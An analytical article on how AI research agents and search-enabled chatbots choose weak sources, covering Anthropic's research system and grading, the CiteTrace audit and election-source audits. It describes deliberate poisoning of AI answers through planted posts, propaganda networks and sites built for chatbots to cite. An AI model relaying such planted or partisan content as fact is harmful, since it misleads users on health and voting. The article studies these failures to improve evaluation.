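# Poor source selection by AI research agents, and why human testers catch what automated grading misses

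## Research agents, automated grading and what Anthropic's testers noticed

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a report with citations. It combines a large language model, the kind of program that also runs chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, with software that lets the model query a search engine and open the pages it finds. Vendors and researchers usually call the activity "deep research". A user types in a question, for example about the makers of a component or the evidence for a medical treatment, and some minutes later receives several pages of prose with links.

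How far to trust a research agent's report depends on the pages behind it. Source selection is the choice of which pages to open, rely on and cite, out of those a search could return, and an agent can do it badly while writing well. In June 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported that people testing early versions of its research agent noticed it kept choosing content farms. These are sites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search, with little expertise or checking. Anthropic also graded the agent's reports automatically, and source quality was one of the criteria. The account is unusual because it comes from engineers who built a working research agent, while much of the evidence on weak sources comes from simpler chat models with a search tool attached. It is an engineering post, though, and has almost no figures on the agent's choice of sources.

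### From question to report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a research agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list, and for each result the agent gets a title, a web address and a snippet, the line or two of text familiar from any search page. A fetch returns the text of one page. After every step the model has the history of the session to work from and picks the next action, until it stops and writes. In their notation the pages gathered along the way form an evidence pool *D*, and the report *r* is a function of the question *q* and that pool:

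*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*)

Under this formula, the agent selects sources while it is filling *D*, before there is any report to read. Someone who reads *r* can follow its citations back to pages in *D*, but can't tell from the report whether the agent left a better page unopened further down the search results.

An older method, retrieval-augmented generation, does not use this loop. Software fetches the passages most similar to the question, and the model answers from them. The survey *Deep Research Agents* (2025) identifies autonomy as the difference, because a research agent plans its own work and changes the plan as results come in. A second survey, *Deep Research* (2025), splits that work into four stages: planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Source selection happens mostly during web exploration, and again during report generation, when the agent chooses which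 of the pages it has collected to cite.

An agent's trajectory (also called a "trace" or "transcript") is the record of its searches, page reads and reasoning before it writes the report. Yu and colleagues argue that most tests of agents grade only the final outcome, and that a faulty process can produce a correct answer. They read samples of trajectories, listed the errors they found and then had a language model sort further cases. One error on the list is "sourcing bias", in which an agent relies too heavily on sources that appeared early or prominently and does not check them against others. This is direct evidence about research agents, drawn from working steps that the user of a finished report would not normally inspect.

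### Anthropic's system of June 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature, which divides the work among several copies of a model. A lead agent plans an approach to the user's question and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the model can hold only 200,000 tokens (word fragments) at once and anything beyond that gets cut off, including the plan.

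The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five in parallel, which each research one part of the question and report back. Each subagent has its own instructions and its own context window, the text it can work with at once. It runs searches, assesses the results and refines its next query. In one test, Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent split the question into tasks for subagents and found the answers, while a single agent searching step by step failed. On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

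When the subagents have reported, the lead agent combines their findings and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it creates further subagents or changes its strategy. If not, it writes the synthesis.

Each subagent gives the lead agent a condensed version of what it read. Anthropic presents this as the point of the design, since no single model could hold all the pages, but it also makes poor sources harder to spot. A subagent that relied on a content farm may report a tidy finding with a number in it, and unless it also passes on a warning, the lead agent has little sign that the number came from a poor page. Anthropic compares passing results through a coordinator to a "game of telephone" and suggests letting subagents save some outputs directly to files.

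A separate component, which Anthropic calls the CitationAgent, adds the citations last. Anthropic published example prompts, the written instructions for each agent, and ArthurChiao's blog has a copy. The lead agent must leave all citations out of its text. The citation agent receives the finished text and the source documents, and it may add a citation only where a document directly supports the claim. It may not change anything else, even the spaces between words. Its output is then compared with the original, and the whole output is rejected if the text has changed.

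The report's wording is therefore fixed before the citation agent adds links. The agent can attach a source to a claim or leave the claim without one. It has no instruction to look for a better source, and it cannot tone down a sentence that relies on a bad one. It checks citation support, which is whether the cited page contains what the report attributes to it. Its instructions do not mention source suitability, which is whether a kind of source is credible enough for the question it is cited on.

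Suppose a report states that a drug causes dizziness in 12% of patients and links to a health page that gives exactly that figure. The page belongs to a content farm, and its writer may have copied the figure from another site or misread it. A careful reader would want the primary source, the document where a fact originates, which here is the clinical trial. For other claims it might be a law, a company filing or a dataset. Yet the dizziness sentence scores well on both standard measures of citations, which are citation precision (the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to) and citation recall (the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations).

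### How Anthropic graded the reports

Anthropic deliberately began with a small set of about 20 queries that represented real usage. Early in development, a single prompt change might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and a handful of cases is enough to see an effect that large.

Grading the answers was harder, because a research report is free text and rarely has one correct form. Anthropic used an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a rubric, which is a list of criteria on which a report is scored. The rubric had five criteria:

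| Criterion | What the judge checked |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Whether the claims match the sources |
| Citation accuracy | Whether the cited sources match the claims |
| Completeness | Whether the report covers every aspect the user asked about |
| Source quality | Whether the agent used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones |
| Tool efficiency | Whether the agent used the right tools a reasonable number of times |

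As defined, factual accuracy means that a claim matches its source, so a false statement copied faithfully from a bad page counts as accurate. The first two criteria therefore both concern how well the report matches its own sources. Completeness concerns coverage, and tool efficiency concerns how the agent ran the search. Source quality is the only criterion that bears directly on which pages the agent chose.

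Anthropic tried using several judges for separate components before settling on a single model call with one prompt, which returned scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass or fail grade. This method was the most consistent and the closest to human judgments, and it let the team grade hundreds of outputs. Comparing a judge with people is a form of meta-evaluation, which tests the grader itself against known errors or human judgments. However, Anthropic doesn't report how closely the judge agreed with people, either overall or on any one criterion. A judge could match people well on completeness but poorly on source quality and still be the best option available.

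Anthropic adds that the method worked especially well when a question had a clear answer, such as which pharmaceutical companies have the three largest research budgets. The judge could then simply check whether the agent had got it right. This is a sound way to test the answer, but it tests source selection only weakly, because content farms often have the right answer too. An agent that takes the three names from a poor page gets the same mark for correctness as one that takes them from the companies' annual filings. Its reliance on poor sources goes unnoticed until one of them gives it a wrong answer.

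### What the testers noticed

Anthropic supplemented its automated grading with human testers, who caught system failures and made-up answers to unusual queries. The testers also noticed that early agents "consistently chose SEO-optimized content farms" over authoritative sources that ranked lower in search results, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is legitimate in itself. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* describes it as helping search engines understand a site's content and helping users find the site and decide whether to visit. A university library or a health ministry may use it too. It becomes a problem when ranking is the purpose of the page. Google's spam policies use the term "scaled content abuse" for generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, with little or no value to visitors. Examples include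 pages scraped or stitched together from other sites and pages mass-produced with generative AI. Google may rank offending sites lower or drop them from its results, so in principle a search engine should have removed the worst of them before an agent saw the results. Anthropic's testers evidently still met plenty of them, though Anthropic does not name the search engine its agents used.

The personal blogs in Anthropic's example show that a source can be authoritative without being official or polished. A blog post by the engineer who designed a piece of software may be the best source on it, and even the primary one. A content farm's article on the same software will often look more professional, with a heading for every question a user might type, but it will only repeat what the writer found elsewhere. To prefer the blog, an agent has to judge who wrote each page and how they know about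 the software.

Anthropic's rubric included a source-quality criterion, under which the judge checked whether the agent had used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. Content farms are a clear example of the latter, yet Anthropic still cites them as something that people find and automated tests miss. A failure to consider source quality therefore doesn't explain the miss, unless Anthropic added the criterion only after the testers reported the problem. That is possible because Anthropic does not date the steps, though the order of its account suggests otherwise.

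Anthropic's account has other, larger gaps. Anthropic says the agents "consistently" chose content farms, but not how often. It does not give the judge's scores for the affected reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judge rated their sources highly, or rated them poorly but passed the reports because of the other four criteria. It is also unclear how the five criteria combined into a pass, or whether the judge could open the cited pages. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts and says this "helped resolve" the problem, but gives no measurements from before or after the change.

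If the failure affected only one query in ten, the chance that 20 independent queries would produce at least one affected report is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it affected half of all queries, at least one affected report is practically certain. "Consistently" sounds closer to half. So if the test queries resembled the ones the testers typed in, the judge very probably did grade reports built on content farms, and the small size of the test set does little to explain why the failure was missed. But Anthropic introduces the finding as one of the edge cases that people find and tests miss, and the testers may have asked about subjects the 20 queries didn't cover.

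The post also suggests that a finished report is a bad place to look for this failure. Users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information", and Anthropic's engineers could not at first tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. The engineers could diagnose such failures only after they set up full tracing of the agents' trajectories.

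Anthropic's later guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, suggests scoring each dimension of a rubric with a separate, isolated judge, whereas in 2025 the company had settled on one judge for everything. For research agents, the guide also recommends checking that the consulted sources are authoritative "rather than simply the first retrieved". This closely matches the testers' complaint, but the guide does not mention the content farms or test whether its recommended grading would have caught them.

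The 2025 account is good evidence that the failure occurred in a real research agent and that it was people who noticed it. It doesn't establish how often the judge missed the failure, and one company's recollection of its early prototypes is a weak basis for a general claim about automated grading. But the grader had a criterion for source quality, so how a report with weak sources could still pass needs explaining.

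## Which sources are unsuitable, and how often AI systems cite them

Anthropic did not publish how often its early agents chose content farms. The best counts come from chat models with a search tool, which look up some pages to answer one question and write a short answer with links. All the measurements in this section are of these models, not research agents. A research agent may work from similar search results, but it reads many more pages, so it has more chances both to pick up a poor source and to find a better one.

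### Kinds of bad choice

The clearest bad choice is to cite a content farm instead of the primary source. For questions about how to vote in the United States, the primary source is the state's election website, because the states run the elections. States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that they directed voters to that website less than half the time. Chatbots may instead cite a site like the Ballot Brief, which one man built with AI and controls. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the site's purpose as influencing what chatbots tell people about the election. In Washington Post tests that Werdmuller quotes, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

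A promotional page may be accurate and still be a poor source for a factual question, because its author picked the facts that help a sale. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CiteTrace, a dataset for measuring bad citations. In one example from the dataset, a person asked whether probiotics make illness less likely after a swim in dirty water, and Perplexity's Sonar model cited a commercial probiotics blog. Political promotion has the same problem. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, put one Democrat at the top and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which presents itself as a local news outlet. All 16 of the Beacon's stories are about that candidate.

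Some pages are honest and may be right, but come from a type of publisher that isn't authoritative enough for the subject. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to explain why people should avoid exercise after donating blood, it repeated a warning about dizziness and bruising almost word for word from a fitness app's blog. The warning may well be true, but a reader with a medical question would still want it from a blood service or a clinical guideline.

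A source of the right type can become unsuitable over time. Registration deadlines and polling places change with every election, and States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* warns that a voter who relies on a page from the previous election can miss a deadline. Retracted papers are harder to spot, because the copy an agent opens may look just as it did on publication, while the retraction notice is on another page.

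An irrelevant page can be authoritative on its own subject. For example, an official page about Ohio's deadlines doesn't help a voter in Michigan. Often the mismatch is smaller. One CiteTrace question asked for the differences between two programs that detect objects in images, and Grok 4.1 Fast cited an introductory tutorial for the exact number of layers in one of them. The tutorial covers that program but doesn't give the number, which comes from the original research paper.

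Finally, several pages may all copy one origin. Chatbots often cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies of news articles rather than the originals, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. Links to four copies look like four confirmations, and someone who checks one citation at a time will not notice that they share an origin. Propagandists can exploit this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes the "Pravda network", a collection of websites and social media accounts that aggregate pro-Russian material, possibly so that chatbots will reproduce it.

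### Why suitability depends on the question

The fitness app's page is a blog, and so were some of the good sources that Anthropic's early agents passed over. An engineer's blog can be the best source on her own software, but it is a poor source on the right dose of a heart drug because she has no special knowledge of medicine.

Seo and colleagues turned this idea into a table that crosses ten subject areas with six types of publisher and gives each combination a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counts as unsuitable. Half of the subject areas are enough to show the pattern:

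| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums score 1 in medicine and 5 in programming, where sites such as Stack Overflow hold tested answers that working programmers rely on. Ten raters for each subject area scored the combinations independently, and their consensus was always less than two points from the table's score. SourceBench, another test of the pages that AI answers cite, applies the same rubric to every page, whatever the subject.

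The table is still crude. It does not account for who wrote a page, so a blog about software scores 2 even if the software's creator wrote it, and the personal blogs that Anthropic's testers wanted would count as failures. Preprints do not qualify as research papers, although they are often the primary source in fields such as machine learning. The left-hand column lists the subject of the cited page, not of the question, so an official tax page cited in answer to a medical question would get a 5.

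The suitability score measures only whether a publisher is too weak for the subject. A separate intent score covers promotional pages. Neither score accounts for age, retraction or copying, and an irrelevant page counts against a system only when a judge looks for the claim on it and doesn't find it.

### What CiteTrace found

The 11,200 questions came from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each. Seo and colleagues chose communities where a good answer takes expertise, companies have a reason to influence the answer, and people make real decisions about safety, cost or design. The communities included medicine, law, personal finance, home improvement and programming. The researchers put the questions to ten models from five providers between 26 March and 9 April 2026. They told each model to search and to answer accurately, but not what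 kind of source to prefer.

The models returned 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. The researchers then tried to download every cited page, and after dropping failed downloads and unusable fragments they had 761,495 pairs of a citation and its source. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled each pair so that it could receive three scores from 1 to 5:

- Intent: whether the page's purpose fits what the user wants. A promotional page gets 1 for a simple factual question and 3 for a request to compare products.
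- Suitability: the score from the table of subjects and publishers.
- Fidelity: whether the cited page supports the claim, which is citation support under another name.

A score of 1 or 2 on any scale counts as a failure, and 5.1% of citations failed on intent, 27.1% on suitability and 30.6% on fidelity. Most of the unsuitable citations scored 2 on suitability, and only 5.6% of all citations scored 1, so the typical unsuitable source was mediocre rather than outrageous. The suitability failure rate was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance, compared with 21.1% for other pages. Almost one in five citations (19.8%) failed on suitability alone, meaning that the page supported the claim and had a fitting purpose but came from the wrong type of publisher.

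The models differed widely:

| Model | Unsuitable source | Distorts its source | From official bodies | From blogs or social media | Answers with an unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% | 41.8% | 5.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.3% | 44.9% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 24.6% | 42.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% | 54.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 24.8% | 40.5% | 19.8% | 26.7% | 57.3% |
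| Sonar | 30.0% | 34.1% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 55.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% | 54.4% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 31.5% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 13.1% | 11.8% | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.5% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 56.3% |

Seo and colleagues see a trade-off between citing good types of source and making claims that the cited pages support, with GPT-5 and Claude Haiku at opposite ends. GPT-5 mostly cited good types of source, but the judge often couldn't find its claims in them. Claude Haiku's claims usually matched the pages it cited, but those pages were often blogs.

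The comparison of source suitability is more reliable than the comparison of how well sources support the claims, because the researchers identified claims differently for each model. For GPT-5, they used the two sentences before each citation marker, which can include material that the citation doesn't concern. For Claude, they used a field called "cited_text" from Anthropic's software interface, and in the fitness example that text is nearly identical to the blog's own. If the field holds a quotation from the page rather than Claude's own sentence, the judge was comparing the page with itself, and Claude would do well whatever it wrote.

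Their example of a GPT-5 distortion is also debatable. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The claim was scored "fabricated", the lowest score, because the figure is not on the page. But the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, or 0.63%, and GPT-5 had only subtracted that from 100%.

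Suitability scores avoid these problems because they require only the page's subject and publisher. The judge agreed with the human majority on about 83% of test pages for each of the two labels. This agreement is high enough to distinguish 8% from 30%, but too low to rank the models near 30%.

The researchers call their failure rates conservative because many blogs and forums blocked the download and so weren't counted. That argument is only partly convincing. About a quarter of the lost citations were PDFs, many of them research papers or official documents that would have scored well. Many of the lost forum pages may also have been about programming, a topic for which forums get the top score.

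AI models can give the same answer while citing sources of very different quality. When asked how much vitamin A is in a gram of fish oil, all ten models concluded that standard fish oil, unlike cod liver oil, contains a negligible amount. According to Seo and colleagues, the two Claude models cited the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, while the Google and Perplexity models cited marketing blogs. All six of Claude's citations supported their claims, but between 80% and 100% of those from the Google and Perplexity models did not.

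Counting all three kinds of failure, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest share of answers with at least one misleading citation, at 96%, and Claude Haiku had the lowest, at 71.3%. In the paper's abstract, the 96% is described as a share of users, but it is a share of answers. For unsuitable sources alone, the share ranged from 21.9% of answers for GPT-5 to 70.6% for Claude Sonnet.

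Claude Sonnet's share of answers with at least one unsuitable source is high partly because it averaged 12.7 citations per answer. If each citation independently had a 31.7% chance of being unsuitable, about 99% of answers that long would contain at least one (1 − 0.683^12.7). The real share is much lower, so unsuitable sources must be concentrated in some answers, while others have none. A research agent's report usually has many more citations than a chat answer. If its unsuitable sources are concentrated in the same way, a typical bad report would have weak sources throughout rather than just one.

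### Whether the search backend is to blame

Seo and colleagues report that the provider accounts for 96% of the variance in source suitability. They suggest that the cause is the search backend (the index and ranking software that a provider's models query) and that the model itself has little influence over which sources it cites.

The 96% describes a smaller thing than it seems to. The researchers took the differences between the ten models' average scores and divided them into differences between providers and differences between models from the same provider. In sums of squares, the standard measure of variation, the provider's share is

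44,370 / (44,370 + 1,823) ≈ 0.96

The denominator leaves out the variation among citations by the same model, which is nearly all of the variation. Suitability scores have a standard deviation of 1.22 over 761,495 citations, so the total sum of squares is about 1.13 million. The provider's share is 44,370 / 1,130,000, or roughly 4%. The provider therefore explains most of the difference between models but very little of the difference between individual citations.

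Attributing differences between providers to their search backends requires a further assumption. Two models from one provider share a search tool, but also much of their training data, the methods used to train them to give good answers, and perhaps hidden instructions about how to use search results. CiteTrace contains no case of one model on two backends, or of models from two providers on the same backend, so it cannot separate these causes. CiteTrace states in its appendix that it does not separate the causal effects of retrieval and generation, and it proposes the right experiment, which is to hold the search results fixed and change the model.

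Some of the comparisons do suggest that unsuitable sources come from the search backend more than from the model. Grok 4.1 Fast cited them at almost the same rate with reasoning as without it. Perplexity's reasoning model distorted its sources about half as often as its non-reasoning model, but its sources were no more suitable. For news, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared the sources in AI answers with the links on search engines' result pages. It found state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates in both, as one would expect if the models mostly pass on what a search returns.

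OpenAI's models fit the theory badly. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini used the same search tool, but GPT-5 mini cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often and blogs more than twice as often. A model can affect the quality of its sources because it writes its own search queries and decides which results to cite.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak et al., 2025), a separate audit that rated the websites chat assistants cited, found an even larger gap within one product. When GPT-5 used its "thinking" mode, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, against 69.8% when it didn't. The share was higher with thinking on all five topics. However, the overall average of 71.4% implies that only about a tenth of the answers used thinking, and the questions that triggered it may have differed in other ways. Together, the comparisons suggest that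 the backend limits which pages a model can cite but leaves the model a real choice among them.

### What other audits of credibility found

Vykopal and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, covering health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. They asked about each claim as a sceptic would and as a believer would, then checked the cited websites against Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of about 8,000 domains. They counted research publications and government websites as credible.

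| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats that cite disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

These non-credible rates are far below CiteTrace's 27.1%, mainly because they count only sites rated low for regularly publishing falsehoods, which the fitness app's blog has probably never done. The calculation also excludes every site without a rating. Content farms are numerous, obscure and short-lived, so many of them would be excluded, and the 2% doesn't show how often assistants cite them.

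The order of the assistants is also nearly the reverse of CiteTrace's. Perplexity ranks first here, but its models cited unsuitable sources about 30% of the time in CiteTrace, where GPT-5, last here, ranked first. Fact-checking sites made up 35% of Perplexity's citations here. Such sites are plentiful for claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, but not for Stack Exchange questions. Vykopal and colleagues also used the assistants' public web pages, while CiteTrace used their developer interfaces. A ranking of assistants by source quality therefore applies only to the questions and settings used to produce it.

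The sources AI systems cite for health questions appear better at first. For *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions on 11 January 2026, requesting sources with links each time. Of the 615 sources it gave, 75.7% came from established institutions. Medical institutions such as the Mayo Clinic supplied 30.6% and government bodies 19.3%.

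However, the 75.7% includes Wikipedia (10.7%), and CiteTrace gives a wiki page on medicine its lowest possible score. Without Wikipedia, the institutional share is 65%. The other 35% consists of Wikipedia, commercial health sites and the websites of individual practices, nearly all of which would probably be unsuitable by CiteTrace's standard. The two studies' findings are therefore closer than their headline figures suggest. Jacques and colleagues also found that 40.7% of the sources predated 2020 or had no date, and a reader can't tell whether an undated page on treatment is still current.

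The results were worse for foreign affairs. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 35% of the answers on foreign policy, and 51% of ChatGPT's, cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and the percentages don't show what each source was cited for. Global Times is a reasonable source for the Chinese government's position, but it is poor evidence that the position is true.

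### Election answers in autumn 2026

The most recent audits concern the American midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard, a company that sells its reliability ratings of news sites, tested whether seven chatbots cited "pink slime", journalists' term for sites that look like independent local newspapers but have undisclosed political backers. Its analysts published the audit in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the main figures. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

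ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). These percentages all exactly fit an equal split of the 168 answers, which would give each chatbot only 24. Copilot's lead over Claude would then be a single answer, and Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok, 17 answers against 7, is harder to attribute to chance.

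The 48.2% also covers only election questions on which a partisan page already existed. NewsGuard built its prompts from recent stories on 12 of the partisan sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增* explains. Those pages may have had little competition from real local newspapers. The audit shows what chatbots do when such a page is available, which is more useful to know about source selection than an overall rate. But anyone who mistakes the figure for an overall rate will be more alarmed than they should be. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

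NPR's journalists reached a similar result without NewsGuard's ratings. The Kalamazoo Beacon belongs to a network of ten sites, each promoting a single Democrat in a close House race. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). NPR too had picked races in which the sites were active.

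A larger study that autumn checked chatbots' answers but not their sources. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how and when to vote were outdated or wrong in October. It is unknown how many of those errors came from a bad page. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used the developer interface. The researchers replied that they had compared results with and without the developer interface and found them similar. The same objection could apply to CiteTrace, which used only developer interfaces.

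The autumn audits come closest to providing figures for the models of late 2026, but their results are published by product, such as "ChatGPT", rather than by model. Seo and colleagues warn that their rankings could reverse within a quarter. Claude's behaviour in the Washington Post's tests suggests that the warning is reasonable. Claude began with established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but by the second round it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief.

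## How an agent comes to choose a weak source

Suppose a user asks a research agent how often a certain blood-pressure drug causes dizziness. The primary source is a clinical trial published as a PDF in a medical journal. In the trial, 5% of patients on the usual dose felt dizzy, compared with 12% on a double dose and 4% on a placebo. Ten other web pages answer the question. One writer took the 12% figure from the trial and left out the dose, and nine others copied that article, so the claim that the drug makes 12% of patients dizzy appears on all ten pages.

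The drug and its figures are invented, but the copying is realistic. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* (2025) also found AI search tools citing syndicated articles. An agent that relies on any of the ten articles will report a dizziness rate more than twice the trial's figure for patients on the usual dose. To avoid that, it has to find the trial, open it, prefer it to the articles, use its figures in the report and cite it. The agent can fail at any of these steps, and there is much better evidence about failures at some steps than at others.

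| Step | How the trial can drop out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The agent searches in words that match the articles better | Plausible |
| Ranking | The articles fill the list of results | Seen by Anthropic's testers, but the cause is plausible, not measured |
| Excerpt | The PDF's snippet doesn't contain the answer | Plausible |
| Opening the page | The journal's site blocks the agent or returns unreadable text | Measured for companies' websites, plausible for PDFs and paywalls |
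| Weighing the page | The agent prefers a page that answers directly or looks authoritative | Measured with altered and planted pages |
| Subagent's summary | The dose disappears from the notes | Measured for citation support, not for source suitability |
| Attaching citations | An article matches the finished sentence better than the trial does | Plausible |

### What the search returns

An agent can reword the user's question before searching. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence in AI search tools: software rewrites the question as a query, a search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking program sorts them, and a model writes an answer from the pages that remain. The wording of the query can favour weak sources. If the agent searches for the drug's brand name and "dizziness", its query matches the wording of a content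 farm's headline, because content farms choose their subjects from what people type. The trial's title has the drug's chemical name and the phrase "efficacy and safety", and dizziness is one row in a table of adverse events. A query that included "randomised trial" would match the trial's PDF much better.

A change in ChatGPT fits this explanation. *AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) cites commercial tracking data showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 86% to 95% within a week in August 2026. Over the same period, queries restricted to official websites rose from almost none to about a quarter of ChatGPT's background searches. The timing suggests that these restricted queries reduced Reddit's share, but OpenAI may have changed its ranking at the same time, and the tracking data can't separate the two effects.

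Ranking then favours pages built to rank. A search engine cannot check a dizziness rate against the trial, so it relies on signals that usually accompany a useful page, such as how closely the text matches the query and how many other sites link to it. A content farm can manufacture these signals, and ten articles with slightly different headlines will match ten slightly different queries. The doctors who ran the trial wrote one paper for other doctors and had little reason to think about search engines. If the agent's search tool returns ten results per query, the ten articles can fill the list, and the agent never finds the paper.

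Anthropic's testers saw this kind of outcome when early agents passed over academic PDFs that ranked lower than content farms, but Anthropic did not test whether the ranking caused the choice. There is firmer evidence that the list a model works from depends on who runs the search. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search tools, six of them Chinese. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu, supplied a fifth of all citations by Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, and none of the citations by the other nine tools. Quality is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Baidu may favour its own platform deliberately, or its index may cover that platform most fully. Either way, something other than quality determines which pages Wenxin can choose from, and the differences between providers in CiteTrace may have a similar origin.

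Sometimes an agent's search returns only weak pages. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues published posts about a concept they had made up, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", from ordinary accounts on public websites. They then asked ten AI search tools about it every day for a week. Eight cited the posts within seven days. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, from the day each tool first cited a post, 94% of Grok's answers linked to one, compared with 45% of Google AI's, 37% of Perplexity's and 35% of ChatGPT's. Perplexity cited the posts but never repeated any of the false details the researchers had planted.

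The tools cited posts on two other subjects much less often: whether AI will replace junior programmers, which many web pages already covered, and an invented keyboard. Of the 1,004 answers the researchers collected on all three subjects, 176 cited a post, and 129 of those were about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. Competition from existing pages probably explains the weak result on programmers, but it can't explain the result on the keyboard, which was just as new to the web as the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The kind of question the researchers asked also differed between subjects.

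A BBC journalist had a similar result with an article on his personal site that named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI answers and ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, while Claude did not, according to Search Engine Journal. The stunt and the Fudan University experiment used search tools, not research agents. They show that these tools will rely on an unknown page when it is the only one on its subject. Neither tested a choice between a weak page and a good one. An agent faces that choice with the trial and the ten articles, provided that the trial appears in its results.

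If the PDF does appear in the search results, the agent first sees only its title, address and snippet. An article's snippet might be "12% of patients report dizziness", which looks like a complete answer, while the PDF's snippet might be the opening of an abstract about blood pressure. Only the article then gives the agent an obvious reason to open it.

The model may receive only part of a page that the agent opens. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) followed a common practice by cutting each web page down to the 512-token passage most similar to the question. For the trial, that passage could be a paragraph about dizziness on the double dose, without the table that gives the other two rates. Here too the cause is plausible, but a test that changes only the excerpt is missing.

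### Whether the page opens

An agent may also be unable to read a good source, even when it ranks first. Many sites use bot controls, which return an error to visitors that look automated. Others use JavaScript to add the text after the page loads. Most agents do not run JavaScript, so they receive a nearly empty page.

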